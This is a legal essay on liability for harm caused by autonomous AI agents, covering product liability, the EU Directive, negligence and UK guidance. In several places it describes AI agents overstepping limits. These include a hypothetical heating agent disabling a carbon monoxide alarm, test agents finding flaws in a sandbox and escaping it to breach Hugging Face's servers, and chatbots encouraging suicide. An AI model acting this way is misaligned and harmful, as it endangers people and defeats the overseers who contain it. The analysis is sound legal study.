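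If AI agents were legal persons, courts would also have to decide how to count them. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed an "algorithmic corporation" to give agents an identity that courts can recognise. *The Static Agent Assumption*, a self-published critique, objects that the scheme presupposes agents that remain stable entities, with a level of intentionality that courts can classify once and rely on. Real agents are hard to count. About 700 attacked Hugging Face, nearly all running on copies of one model. A court could treat them as one defendant or as 700, and OpenAI would pay any damages in either case.

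## Product liability when the product chooses its own actions

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product. Someone who falls from a badly made ladder has to prove that the ladder was defective, but not that anyone at the factory was careless. This is attractive when nobody at the developer knew or intended what an AI system would do. But the injured person still has to prove a defect, and judges developed the definition of a defect in cases about products that don't choose their own actions, such as ladders, cars and bottles.

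### Three kinds of defect

A ladder has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory different from what its maker intended, for instance with a cracked rung. It has a design defect if every ladder of that model is too dangerous, perhaps because the feet slip on tiles. It has what US courts call a warning defect if the maker didn't tell users something they needed to know to use it safely, such as the maximum load.

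Suppose a company sells an agent that runs the heating in people's homes. A family asks it to keep the house at 20 degrees. The carbon monoxide alarm keeps shutting off the boiler, so the agent disables the alarm, and the family ends up in hospital. Nobody designed the agent to do this, and it had never done anything similar in testing.

The family's claim would probably fail if they alleged a manufacturing defect. Their copy of the model is identical to every other copy and ran as the developer released it. They could argue that the developer intended the model to leave alarms alone, so a model that disables one departs from its intended design. But no maker intends its product to injure people, so by that reasoning almost every dangerous product would have a manufacturing defect.

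A failure-to-warn claim requires a specific risk that the developer could have warned about. The owner would learn nothing about alarms from a notice that the agent "may act unexpectedly," and a guest asleep upstairs would never have read it. Ramakrishnan notes that the "heeding presumption," which courts apply to such claims, lets a claimant reach a jury with fairly weak evidence that a proper warning would have changed anything. The presumption does not help when nobody could have described the risk.

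### Two tests for a dangerous design

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family has a strong case under this test because an ordinary consumer would not expect a heating system to switch off a carbon monoxide alarm. The family does not have to show that the developer could have predicted this.

Consumer expectations change, however. Someone who has read a year of news about agents deleting databases may expect an agent to do something alarming occasionally, and a court that lowered its standard to match would reward developers for the industry's bad record. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court also limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safe performance people can judge from everyday experience. Jurors know what an alarm is for, but they don't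 know how often an agent that checks a hospital's drug orders ought to miss a dangerous combination.

The other test, called risk-utility, weighs a design's dangers against its benefits and usually depends on whether a reasonable safer design existed. States differ on who must prove what. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm. The defendant then loses unless it proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time of manufacture, and what that design would have cost. A Texas statute requires the claimant to prove that a safer design existed and was technologically and economically feasible.

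The obvious safer design for the heating agent gives it no access to the alarm, and would have cost almost nothing. But the developer can fairly reply that this is hindsight, because the agent might just as well have kept the boiler running by blocking a vent or overriding a pressure switch. Solving the whole problem would require an agent that reliably avoids dangerous shortcuts, and no developer knows how to build one. In Texas, a claimant who needs that design to win will lose. In California, the lack of a safer design counts in the developer's favour, but jurors could still decide that the agent was too dangerous for the convenience it offered.

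Claimants might propose a less capable model as the safer design. Courts tend to be sceptical of that kind of argument because it substitutes a different product, like proposing a saloon car as the safer design for a convertible. Claimants would do better to point to restrictions around the model, such as narrow permissions or human approval before irreversible steps. Engineers can build these without understanding why the model behaves as it does, so the risk-utility test works fairly well for an opaque system, provided that some outer restraint would have worked. The test is harder to apply when the system looks for ways around the restraint. OpenAI had a sandbox, but its agents found flaws in it. A claimant could propose a sandbox without those flaws as the safer design, but that design was easy to describe only after the agents had found them.

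Ramakrishnan doubts that "design" is the right word for much of how a model is made. Engineers don't design its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour); an automated process of trial and error discovers them. A claimant can sensibly challenge a developer's standing instructions to a model, such as an instruction to give high priority to pleasing the user. But the real complaint may be that the developer tested too little and released a model with a hidden dangerous tendency. Asking jurors about the cost of "an alternative design" is then a roundabout way of asking how much testing was enough. It also distracts them from what employees did after release, such as failing to monitor how people were using the model.

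Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University and probably the most prominent defender of product liability for AI, responds that claimants can cite developers' choices as evidence in a product claim, from how they cleaned the training data to how they tested the model. Ramakrishnan accepts this but thinks the product framework will sometimes distort the importance of those choices. He may be right about jurors' attention, though he offers no evidence of how real juries behave. He also says the risk-utility test is close to negligence in content. If so, whether a claim is labeled product liability or negligence should matter less than either side suggests.

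### Inferring a defect from the failure

A claimant can sometimes establish that a product was defective without identifying the defect. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from one and other causes do not fully explain it. This rule is often called the malfunction doctrine. For example, if a new bottle of lemonade explodes on the table, the claimant does not have to show what was wrong with the glass.

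This suits opaque systems because the claimant does not need to understand them. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a case go to trial over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the driver's experts couldn't identify the exact flaw in its software. The family with the heating agent could likewise argue that a properly working agent doesn't target an alarm, without having to explain why the model did.

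The doctrine requires some agreement about what counts as working properly. A car that speeds up when the driver brakes has malfunctioned, and so has an agent that hires a hitman. But if an agent sells a pensioner's shares the week before they double in value, it may just have been wrong, as human advisers often are. The doctrine works best for obvious failures, and many of the harms from general-purpose agents will be less clear.

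The claimant also has to address other possible causes. The owner may have given a reckless instruction, the installer may have given the agent more access than the developer recommended, or a stranger could have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read. The companies involved will blame each other's settings, and without logs the family may be unable to rule out any of these causes. The defence can't settle the matter by running the agent again, because a hundred harmless runs would show only that the failure is rare. Copies of the same model behave differently from one run to the next. For example, a few of the agents that could have joined the attack on Hugging Face refused.

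Ramakrishnan, who wants a similar rule in negligence law, is open to strict product liability for some kinds of model behaviour. He would limit it to egregious cases, such as a model actively encouraging a user's plainly psychotic delusions, where the behaviour itself is strong evidence that the developer was careless.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The first major US ruling on whether a chatbot is a product came in a lawsuit over the suicide of Sewell Setzer III. He began using Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters, shortly after he turned 14 in April 2023. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the lawsuit alleged that his mental health severely declined soon afterwards, and that the app manipulated users with characters that passed themselves off as real people and even lovers. He told the chatbots that he was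 thinking of suicide, and he killed himself in February 2024.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. One of her claims was strict liability for defective design. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the chatbot was software and not a tangible good.

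On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for those of Garcia's claims that arose from defects in the app itself, but not for those that arose from ideas or expressions within it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. Conway replied that they failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism.

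Google also stayed in the case. Garcia accused it of supplying a component, the language model, and of helping Character Technologies distribute a defective product. In 2021, before the founders left Google to start the company, Google employees allegedly worried that users would read too much into such a model's words. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not, at this stage, consider anything Google had done since then to correct the problem.

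Judge Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she assumed that the claimant's allegations were true and asked whether they would amount to a legal claim. She did not find that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. She was not prepared to treat the app's output as protected speech at that stage, which left the question open. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle on confidential terms, so there was no trial or appeal. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but none has to follow it.

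The ruling is also less useful for unpredictable agents than it may seem, because Garcia complained mainly about features people had chosen, such as the lifelike characters and the lack of age checks. If a model produces a harmful sentence that nobody planned, a defendant will argue that the claim concerns expression rather than the app. That argument may matter less for agents, since an action such as disabling an alarm expresses little.

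### Later lawsuits and bills

Other families have since sued. The parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself brought *Raine v. OpenAI* in a California court in August 2025, and OpenAI responded that he had been mentally ill before he used ChatGPT. *Shamblin v. OpenAI* followed in November. In December a bank acting for a woman's estate sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her son's delusions before he killed her. That claim is harder to fit into the consumer expectations test, because the victim was not the user.

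Ramakrishnan says US law is unsettled on whether AI models and other software are products. A Missouri appeals court held in 2025 that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. A federal judge in California has treated some design features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge held that the platforms are not products but let negligence claims against them proceed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes *Garcia* as an extension of the social media cases, with courts looking at what a feature does instead of whether it is tangible.

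Congress could settle whether AI systems are products. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and allow injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General to sue developers under federal law. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Congress does not appear to have enacted it. If it did, courts would still have to decide what makes a trained model's design defective.

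British law has changed even less. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the EU's 1985 rules, which were written for physical goods. According to the Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Law Commission opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 on treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

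### The EU's Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces the 1985 rules. It defines products to include software, whether installed or accessed through the cloud, and its preamble treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Information does not count as a product, so a publisher is not liable under the directive for the content of an e-book.

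A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is "entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This test is better than asking what consumers actually expect, because repeated incidents do not lower the safety they are entitled to. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes. The developer of the heating agent therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the agent's behaviour was unexpected.

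Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The new Directive removes this defence where the defect lies in software, or in the lack of an update needed for safety, and the manufacturer still controls the product. The ability to send out updates counts as control. Nearly every commercial AI developer has that ability, so its responsibility continues for as long as it can change the model. The Directive does not require that the developer supervised what the model did, or that anyone was able to.

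The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but judges can order a defendant to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. A judge must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when it has to.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage. The preamble includes products that lack a legally required means of recording what they do.
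- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that a defect is likely.

The third of these resembles the American malfunction doctrine, and the preamble's example is an exploding glass bottle. The last goes further and would help a patient injured by an AI system's drug recommendation even if the system had not obviously malfunctioned. The patient would not have to explain how the system works or why that makes the case hard to prove. A similar presumption applies to causation. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions, but a developer that doesn't understand its own model may find that difficult. The developer, rather than the injured person, would then be at a disadvantage because no one understands the system.

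The Directive is much narrower about what people can recover. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and destruction of data that isn't used professionally. Only human beings can claim, though others can take over their claims or bring them on their behalf. The Directive doesn't impose liability for purely financial loss, privacy violations or discrimination. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear the losses from an AI agent. A company that sells agents under its own brand would be liable under the Directive for injuries, but not for those losses. PocketOS couldn't recover anything under the Directive for its deleted database either.

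### A defect that nobody could have found

Developers keep the "development-risk defence", which matters a great deal for unpredictable systems. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, even if the manufacturer was unaware of it. This test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so if a developer can still update a model, the defence gets weaker as researchers publish more about how such models fail.

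Much will depend on how courts describe the defect. The heating company would say that nobody could have discovered that this agent would disable this alarm. The family would say that the defect was a tendency to remove obstacles to the agent's goal, which researchers had written about for years. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) states that the test is specific to the product and the defect in question, which helps the company somewhat. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour helps the family, but a preamble only guides interpretation and can't remove a defence that the articles expressly provide. The family seems to have the better argument, because a developer that knows its model can find its own routes to a goal has already discovered the relevant risk. After the OpenAI and METR reports of August 2026, a developer would struggle to claim ignorance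 of that risk.

Member states may drop the defence in some circumstances. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine states that have chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland has never had it and does not plan to add it. A Finnish family could therefore recover damages for a defect that no one could have found, while a German family with the same agent could not.

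### Who has met the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and many will miss that deadline. Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its act on 27 October, so at least four states are ready. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland counted 13 states that had reported no significant progress.

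On 4 December, Austria and Ireland were still behind. Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament, as Januschewsky complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Ireland's responsible department promised to meet the deadline but had not published a draft, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Northern Ireland, which must adopt the Directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, had made no significant progress by September.

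A delay matters because an EU directive binds governments, and an injured person generally can't rely on one directly against a private company. Victims in a late state would have to use the older national law, which may not count software as a product. The older law also continues to apply to products put on the market before the changeover. A chatbot that went on sale in 2025 stays under the older law until its developer substantially modifies it, after which the Directive treats it as a new product.

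The national laws will also differ. Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants who have difficulty proving their case, even if the difficulty is not "excessive", and Reed Smith questions whether the Directive allows this. German judges will be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and software firms. This could help the family with the heating agent if the company that sold it had built it on someone else's model and knew little about how that model fails. But A&O Shearman notes that third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and that a court can't presume a defect from their silence. Model developers will probably claim that much of what they know about their models is a trade secret.

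### Systems that nobody sold

All of this assumes that there is a product on the market. Ramakrishnan points out that US product liability covers only businesses that sell or otherwise distribute a product, and that much of what AI developers do involves neither. He gives several examples:

- Internal use: a developer has an unreleased model promote its other chatbots on message boards. The model encourages a stranger's delusions about his brother, and the stranger attacks the brother.
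- Open release: a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, and the model persuades a teenager to harm himself. If the developer did this for commercial advantage, product liability arguably applies. If it had no such motive, product liability almost certainly does not.
- Private access: a developer considers a model too dangerous to release but gives a copy to a testing firm without proper checks. A criminal on the firm's staff steals it.

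The same goes for a thief who takes the weights from the developer's servers. Negligence law can still apply in each case, and Ramakrishnan concludes that product liability can supplement but not replace it.

The Hugging Face breach is an example of internal use. Hugging Face's lawyers could argue that GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model in the attack that OpenAI sold, is a product wherever it runs. A US judge would probably reply that OpenAI was running the attacking copies itself, with the usual filters off, and that selling other copies had nothing to do with the harm.

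The European Union's Directive goes further than US law here. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It applies when a business places a product on the market or "puts into service" a product that was not on the market before, which means using it for the first time in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. The preamble gives lifts, machinery and medical devices as examples. A company in Lyon that builds an agent to drive the forklifts in its own warehouse also seems to fit the definition, so a visitor run over by a forklift could claim compensation even though the company never sold the agent.

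Hugging Face still could not claim compensation under the Directive, because the breach happened in July 2026, before the new rules apply. Even under those rules, it would have to show that OpenAI had put the model into service in the EU and that running a security test counts as commercial use. Its claim would fail anyway because it is a company and its systems are professional property. Its users would not have a claim merely because an agent had copied their data, since the Directive compensates for destroyed or corrupted data but not for leaks. If agents had deleted a hobbyist's personal files from the site, the Directive would cover that type of damage, but she would still have to meet its other conditions.

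Supporters of product liability can reply that US courts have extended it before. In 1970 the California Supreme Court extended it from sellers to businesses that lease goods, and in *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021) an appeals court applied it to an online marketplace. The judges in *Loomis* considered whether the defendant could help make the product safe, whether it might be the only business the victim could reach, and whether it could spread the cost of compensation. All three considerations support holding a developer liable when it uses its own model. Ramakrishnan objects that the earlier cases all involved a chain of distribution, and that dropping this requirement would have bad side effects. For example, a hobbyist who downloads a free model and puts it in a small app could become liable for its defects along with the developer.

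This is a good objection to extending product liability to every free release. It is a weaker objection to covering a company's internal use of its own system for business, which need not affect hobbyists. The Directive makes roughly this distinction. It excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, but includes products that businesses make for themselves.

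European politicians are now arguing about what the Directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that recent incidents have revived calls for such rules, including for harm during testing and before commercial release. By late October, the centrist parties in the European Parliament had split over the idea (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy already has a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

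## The duty of care when conduct cannot be foreseen or supervised

Under the tort of negligence, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, whether or not they have sold anything. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argue in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that this duty already binds the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Ramakrishnan has since called negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to them. It seems to suit a system nobody supervises, because the court judges the people behind the system rather than the system itself. But a court can find those people careless only if they could have acted more carefully.

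### The four elements

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates for that kind of harm. Abungu (2026) opens an article on foreseeability with a hospital that relies on an AI agent for scheduling. Suppose such an agent repeatedly moves an urgent patient down the list to keep the operating theatres full, and she loses a kidney.

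Of the elements of negligence, duty depends least on human oversight. The hospital owes its patient a duty whether it plans operations with an agent or on a whiteboard. The agent's developer may owe her one too, even if nobody watched the agent, provided it could foresee that a scheduling error would put patients at risk. Her difficulty is more likely to be procedural. In the United States a judge decides whether a duty exists, often before the claimant has seen the defendant's documents. A judge who looks closely at the facts at that point may dismiss the case because the claimant lacks facts that only the developer has. Abungu would have courts decide duty by clear categories that favour claimants, and leave the detailed inquiry for breach and causation.

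Proving breach requires the most from the patient, who has to say what a reasonable hospital or developer would have done differently, such as checking the list every morning or forbidding the agent to postpone urgent cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

To prove causation, she has to show that the missing precaution would have saved her kidney, which means showing that a nurse who read the list would have noticed one patient moving down it. That is hard without logs, and harder if no human could have followed what the agent was doing. Some victims won't get this far. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, or whose AI it was.

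A claim by Hugging Face could fail for lack of damage, an issue that has little to do with oversight. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that repeatedly gets into a company's database and destroys nothing, but forces the company to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. He thinks tort law currently gives that company no remedy, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which the California Supreme Court refused to stop a former employee from emailing Intel's staff because his messages had not harmed its computers. Hugging Face is in a similar position. Its lawyers could argue that a server is damaged if it can't be trusted until it is rebuilt. That argument isn't hopeless, but a judge could reject it however careless OpenAI had been.

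### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about an absent watchman. In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank with her cargo of flour. Her bargee, who could have raised the alarm in time to save her, had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether her owner should have kept him on board. He reasoned that a person is careless to omit a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

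B < P × L

Hand decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P is how much the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose a firm runs agents that could cause outsiders a loss of $50 million, and monitoring them properly would cost $2 million a year.

| | Yearly risk without monitoring | Yearly risk with monitoring | Expected loss avoided each year | Is it careless not to monitor? |
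|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 4% | 1% | 3% × $50m = $1.5m | No |
| High estimate | 20% | 5% | 15% × $50m = $7.5m | Yes |

The firm behaves the same way in both rows. It is careless if monitoring would cut the yearly risk by more than four percentage points, but nobody can measure whether it would. Hand could draw on long experience of barges breaking loose in a crowded harbour, but an agent introduced in March has no such record, and its June replacement may behave differently. Two experts testifying honestly to a jury could therefore disagree about which row's figures are right.

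Juries seldom do this calculation, but the formula shows when the uncertainty matters. Monitoring that cost only $20,000 a year would be worth having if it cut the risk by more than 0.04 percentage points, and the firm would struggle to find an expert who thought it would cut the risk by less. The Hugging Face breach looks more like this case, because OpenAI already had monitoring software, and extending it to these tests would probably have cost little compared with the harm that tens of thousands of hacking agents could do. A court could call the failure to extend it careless without settling on a probability.

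The formula gives an odd result when nobody can supervise the system. If the risk is 20% with or without monitoring, monitoring avoids no loss, and a firm that skips it isn't careless. The only remaining precaution is not to run the agents, and its burden is everything the firm and its customers would give up. The expected loss is $10 million a year, so running the agents would be careless if they were worth $6 million a year and reasonable if they were worth $30 million. Judges rarely ask a jury to decide whether a whole line of business is worthwhile, so a claimant who can't point to a smaller precaution will usually lose.

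### Foreseeing the kind of harm

The law treats people as negligent only if they could have foreseen the harm. The law professor Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that this rule would leave many victims of AI errors without compensation. He focused mainly on people who rely on AI systems, such as doctors, financial advisers and drivers of partly automated cars. Systems that detect patterns people would miss also make mistakes that their users would not expect. A doctor may know that a diagnostic system is wrong in 2% of cases but be unable to tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. Selbst concluded that such errors are a statistical certainty of using the technology and no longer the operator's fault. He doubted that familiarity with AI would be enough for courts to solve the problem, as it has been with other inventions.

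Lior (2024) writes in *Holding AI Accountable* that developers often make a similar argument, claiming that they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. This argument is weaker than Selbst's, because someone can foresee harm without being able to explain the decision that caused it. A dog's owner, for example, may know that dogs bite without knowing why theirs bit the postman.

The usual reply to Selbst is that a defendant need only have foreseen the kind of harm, not the way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned one of them badly. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed his claim because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving paraffin lamps where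 children could reach them. By the same reasoning, OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents with hacking skills and a route to the internet might break into somebody's computers, not that they would build a message board and go looking for a scoring program.

Courts don't always describe the harm so broadly. A year after *Hughes*, the Court of Appeal heard *Doughty v Turner*. A lid had fallen into a vat of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later an unknown reaction made the liquid erupt over a factory worker standing nearby. His employer could have foreseen a splash, but the judges treated an eruption as a different kind of accident, and the worker lost. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable" and say that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair.

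The incidents of 2026 make a narrow description harder to defend. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) writes that tort law struggles with agents because the developer may not have "specifically foreseen" the path to harm. That is true of the Hugging Face breach, but the law has not required specific foresight since *Hughes*. The general risk was also publicly known. In May 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described an imaginary company whose researchers ask a model for a computer worm, which then finds a hole in the test environment and spreads around the world. OpenAI had a more direct warning in May 2026, when its own agents used the package service to reach the internet.

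A court has to judge OpenAI by what a reasonable developer would have known in July, so the August reports cannot count against it, though they will count against a developer whose agents do the same thing in 2027. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may go further and treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. This is only a prediction, but it is plausible because most accidents look foreseeable afterwards.

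I think the reply to Selbst succeeds for developers more clearly than for the doctor.

A doctor who uses an AI system can foresee that it will sometimes be wrong, but that knowledge is no use to her if she can't tell when. The developer can test the system, restrict it or withhold it.

### From watching to deciding

Nobody can watch 1,200 agents the way a careful driver watches the road, so the duty of care moves to the decisions people can make about whether to build a system, how to test and contain it, and when to release it. OpenAI could have turned its monitors on, or kept the tests stopped in July, without anyone following an agent in real time.

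As with safer product designs, some precautions work even when nobody understands the system. A firm with several thousand trading agents can cap each agent's spending, and an engineer who can't follow an agent's change to the payroll program can run the changed program on last month's wages and compare the totals. If an agent may look for ways around its limits, the developer has to decide whether the sandbox is secure enough to test the agent at all.

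This shift also makes it easier to meet the test proposed by Fraser and Suzor, under which accountability makes sense only where one party has both knowledge and control. Before release, a developer usually has as much of both as anyone will. Afterwards, different parties may have them, since the scheduling agent's developer knows how the model fails while the hospital decides what it may do. At OpenAI, different employees had the knowledge and the control, but that is a poor excuse in a negligence claim, because a careful company makes sure warnings reach the people who can act on them.

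A more pessimistic essay in Noema argues that developers are liable only if they skip well-established precautions that the claimant can prove would have prevented the injury. A developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for a criminal's misuse of its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

The essay puts too much weight on whether a precaution is well established. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The essay's point about proof is stronger. Other tugs had heard the forecast and taken shelter, so it was fairly clear that working radios would have led these two to do the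 same. It is much less clear that a better sandbox would have held agents that were searching for a way out.

### Ramakrishnan's two reforms

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives largely because it is general. One model can write code, talk to teenagers and run a shop, and a duty of reasonable care covers all of these, whether or not the developer sold the model. A court deciding what was reasonable can also consider benefits to outsiders, such as when a model with hacking skills helps people fix security holes. But he sees two gaps that judges should fill.

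The first concerns financial loss, emotional distress and loss of liberty, which negligence law protects against only in limited circumstances. Suppose a shopkeeper uses an AI agent to detain suspected shoplifters, and the agent locks in an innocent customer because its developer never tested it for such mistakes. False imprisonment is an intentional tort, and most courts recognise no duty to avoid causing it carelessly. The customer therefore has no claim against the developer.

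To fill this gap, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer was careless. This duty is narrower than a general duty to avoid causing distress or financial loss, which he rejects and which might, among other things, let users sue over the retirement of a chatbot they had grown attached to. He suggests that courts could even draw on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for the narrower duty. If they also extended that duty to agents that escape from a test, Hugging Face might have the claim it otherwise lacks.

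His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023). New York's highest court let the victim of a fraud sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, although the loss was purely financial. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is even closer to the wrong because it made the agent rather than hiring it. However, the court stressed that the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he was a risk. The developer of a new model may have no such history, although Ramakrishnan replies that researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests. His argument from developers' safety commitments to the US government seems weaker because, as he admits, a victim could struggle to show that she had relied on them.

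His second reform would make breach easier to prove by bringing product liability's malfunction doctrine into negligence. A claimant who showed a clear malfunction could then reach a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. Negligence law already has a similar rule, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, and the court let him recover without showing how it happened, because barrels don't normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

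One American version of the rule applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Ramakrishnan thinks this requirement would do little to identify careless developers. He prefers a version that applies when accidents of this type ordinarily result from carelessness by people in the defendant's position. To make it more precise, he would count a model as malfunctioning if it did something that would be seriously unlawful for a human, or violated a clear expectation of safety. This would help claimants who can't find an expert witness. Many independent specialists used to work for the large developers, and their organisations depend on those developers for access to models. A bolder version would require the developer to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

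The analogy with the barrel works only if careful developers can prevent the malfunction. A falling barrel is evidence of carelessness because careful warehousemen don't drop barrels. If even the most careful developer's models occasionally encourage a suicide or break into a server, the malfunction is weak evidence that the developer was careless. A jury that found against the developer anyway would in effect be imposing liability without fault. That might be a good result in egregious cases, but it is a bigger change than Ramakrishnan's word "incremental" suggests.

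### The UK statement on AI harms

English courts have decided few cases about harm from AI, but they now have detailed guidance. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on 7 July 2026 (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026), four days before agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges, chairs it. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, as the statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues is titled, covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. It doesn't bind any court, but Whittaker, one of the experts the drafters consulted, notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

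The taskforce thinks existing law is adequate. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This test resembles the one in *Hughes*, but it concerns the kind of act instead of the kind of harm, which could matter. The developer of the scheduling agent could hardly deny that a bad schedule might injure a patient, but it might argue that nobody could have expected the agent to demote urgent cases on purpose.

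A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thinks courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the law further. This seems to conflict with the prediction that liability is "highly likely". The two are compatible if the prediction covers agents that misbehave in familiar ways and the doubt covers agents whose conduct surprises everyone. In that case, each new incident makes some surprising conduct familiar and so brings it under the prediction.

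The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, partly because such a model has so many uses that a claimant may struggle to show that any one of them was foreseeable. Ramakrishnan favours negligence because the models are so versatile, but on this reasoning their versatility would protect developers from negligence claims. Claimants would more often sue the firm that built an application on the model. A&O Shearman describes such firms as the "squeezed middle", because they may have to compensate their customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer.

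An application developer may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has issued updates to address risks. This could discourage firms from issuing updates, much as liability can discourage them from investigating harm. A&O Shearman thinks the incentive to withhold updates is weak, because doing so makes both an injury and a finding of carelessness more likely.

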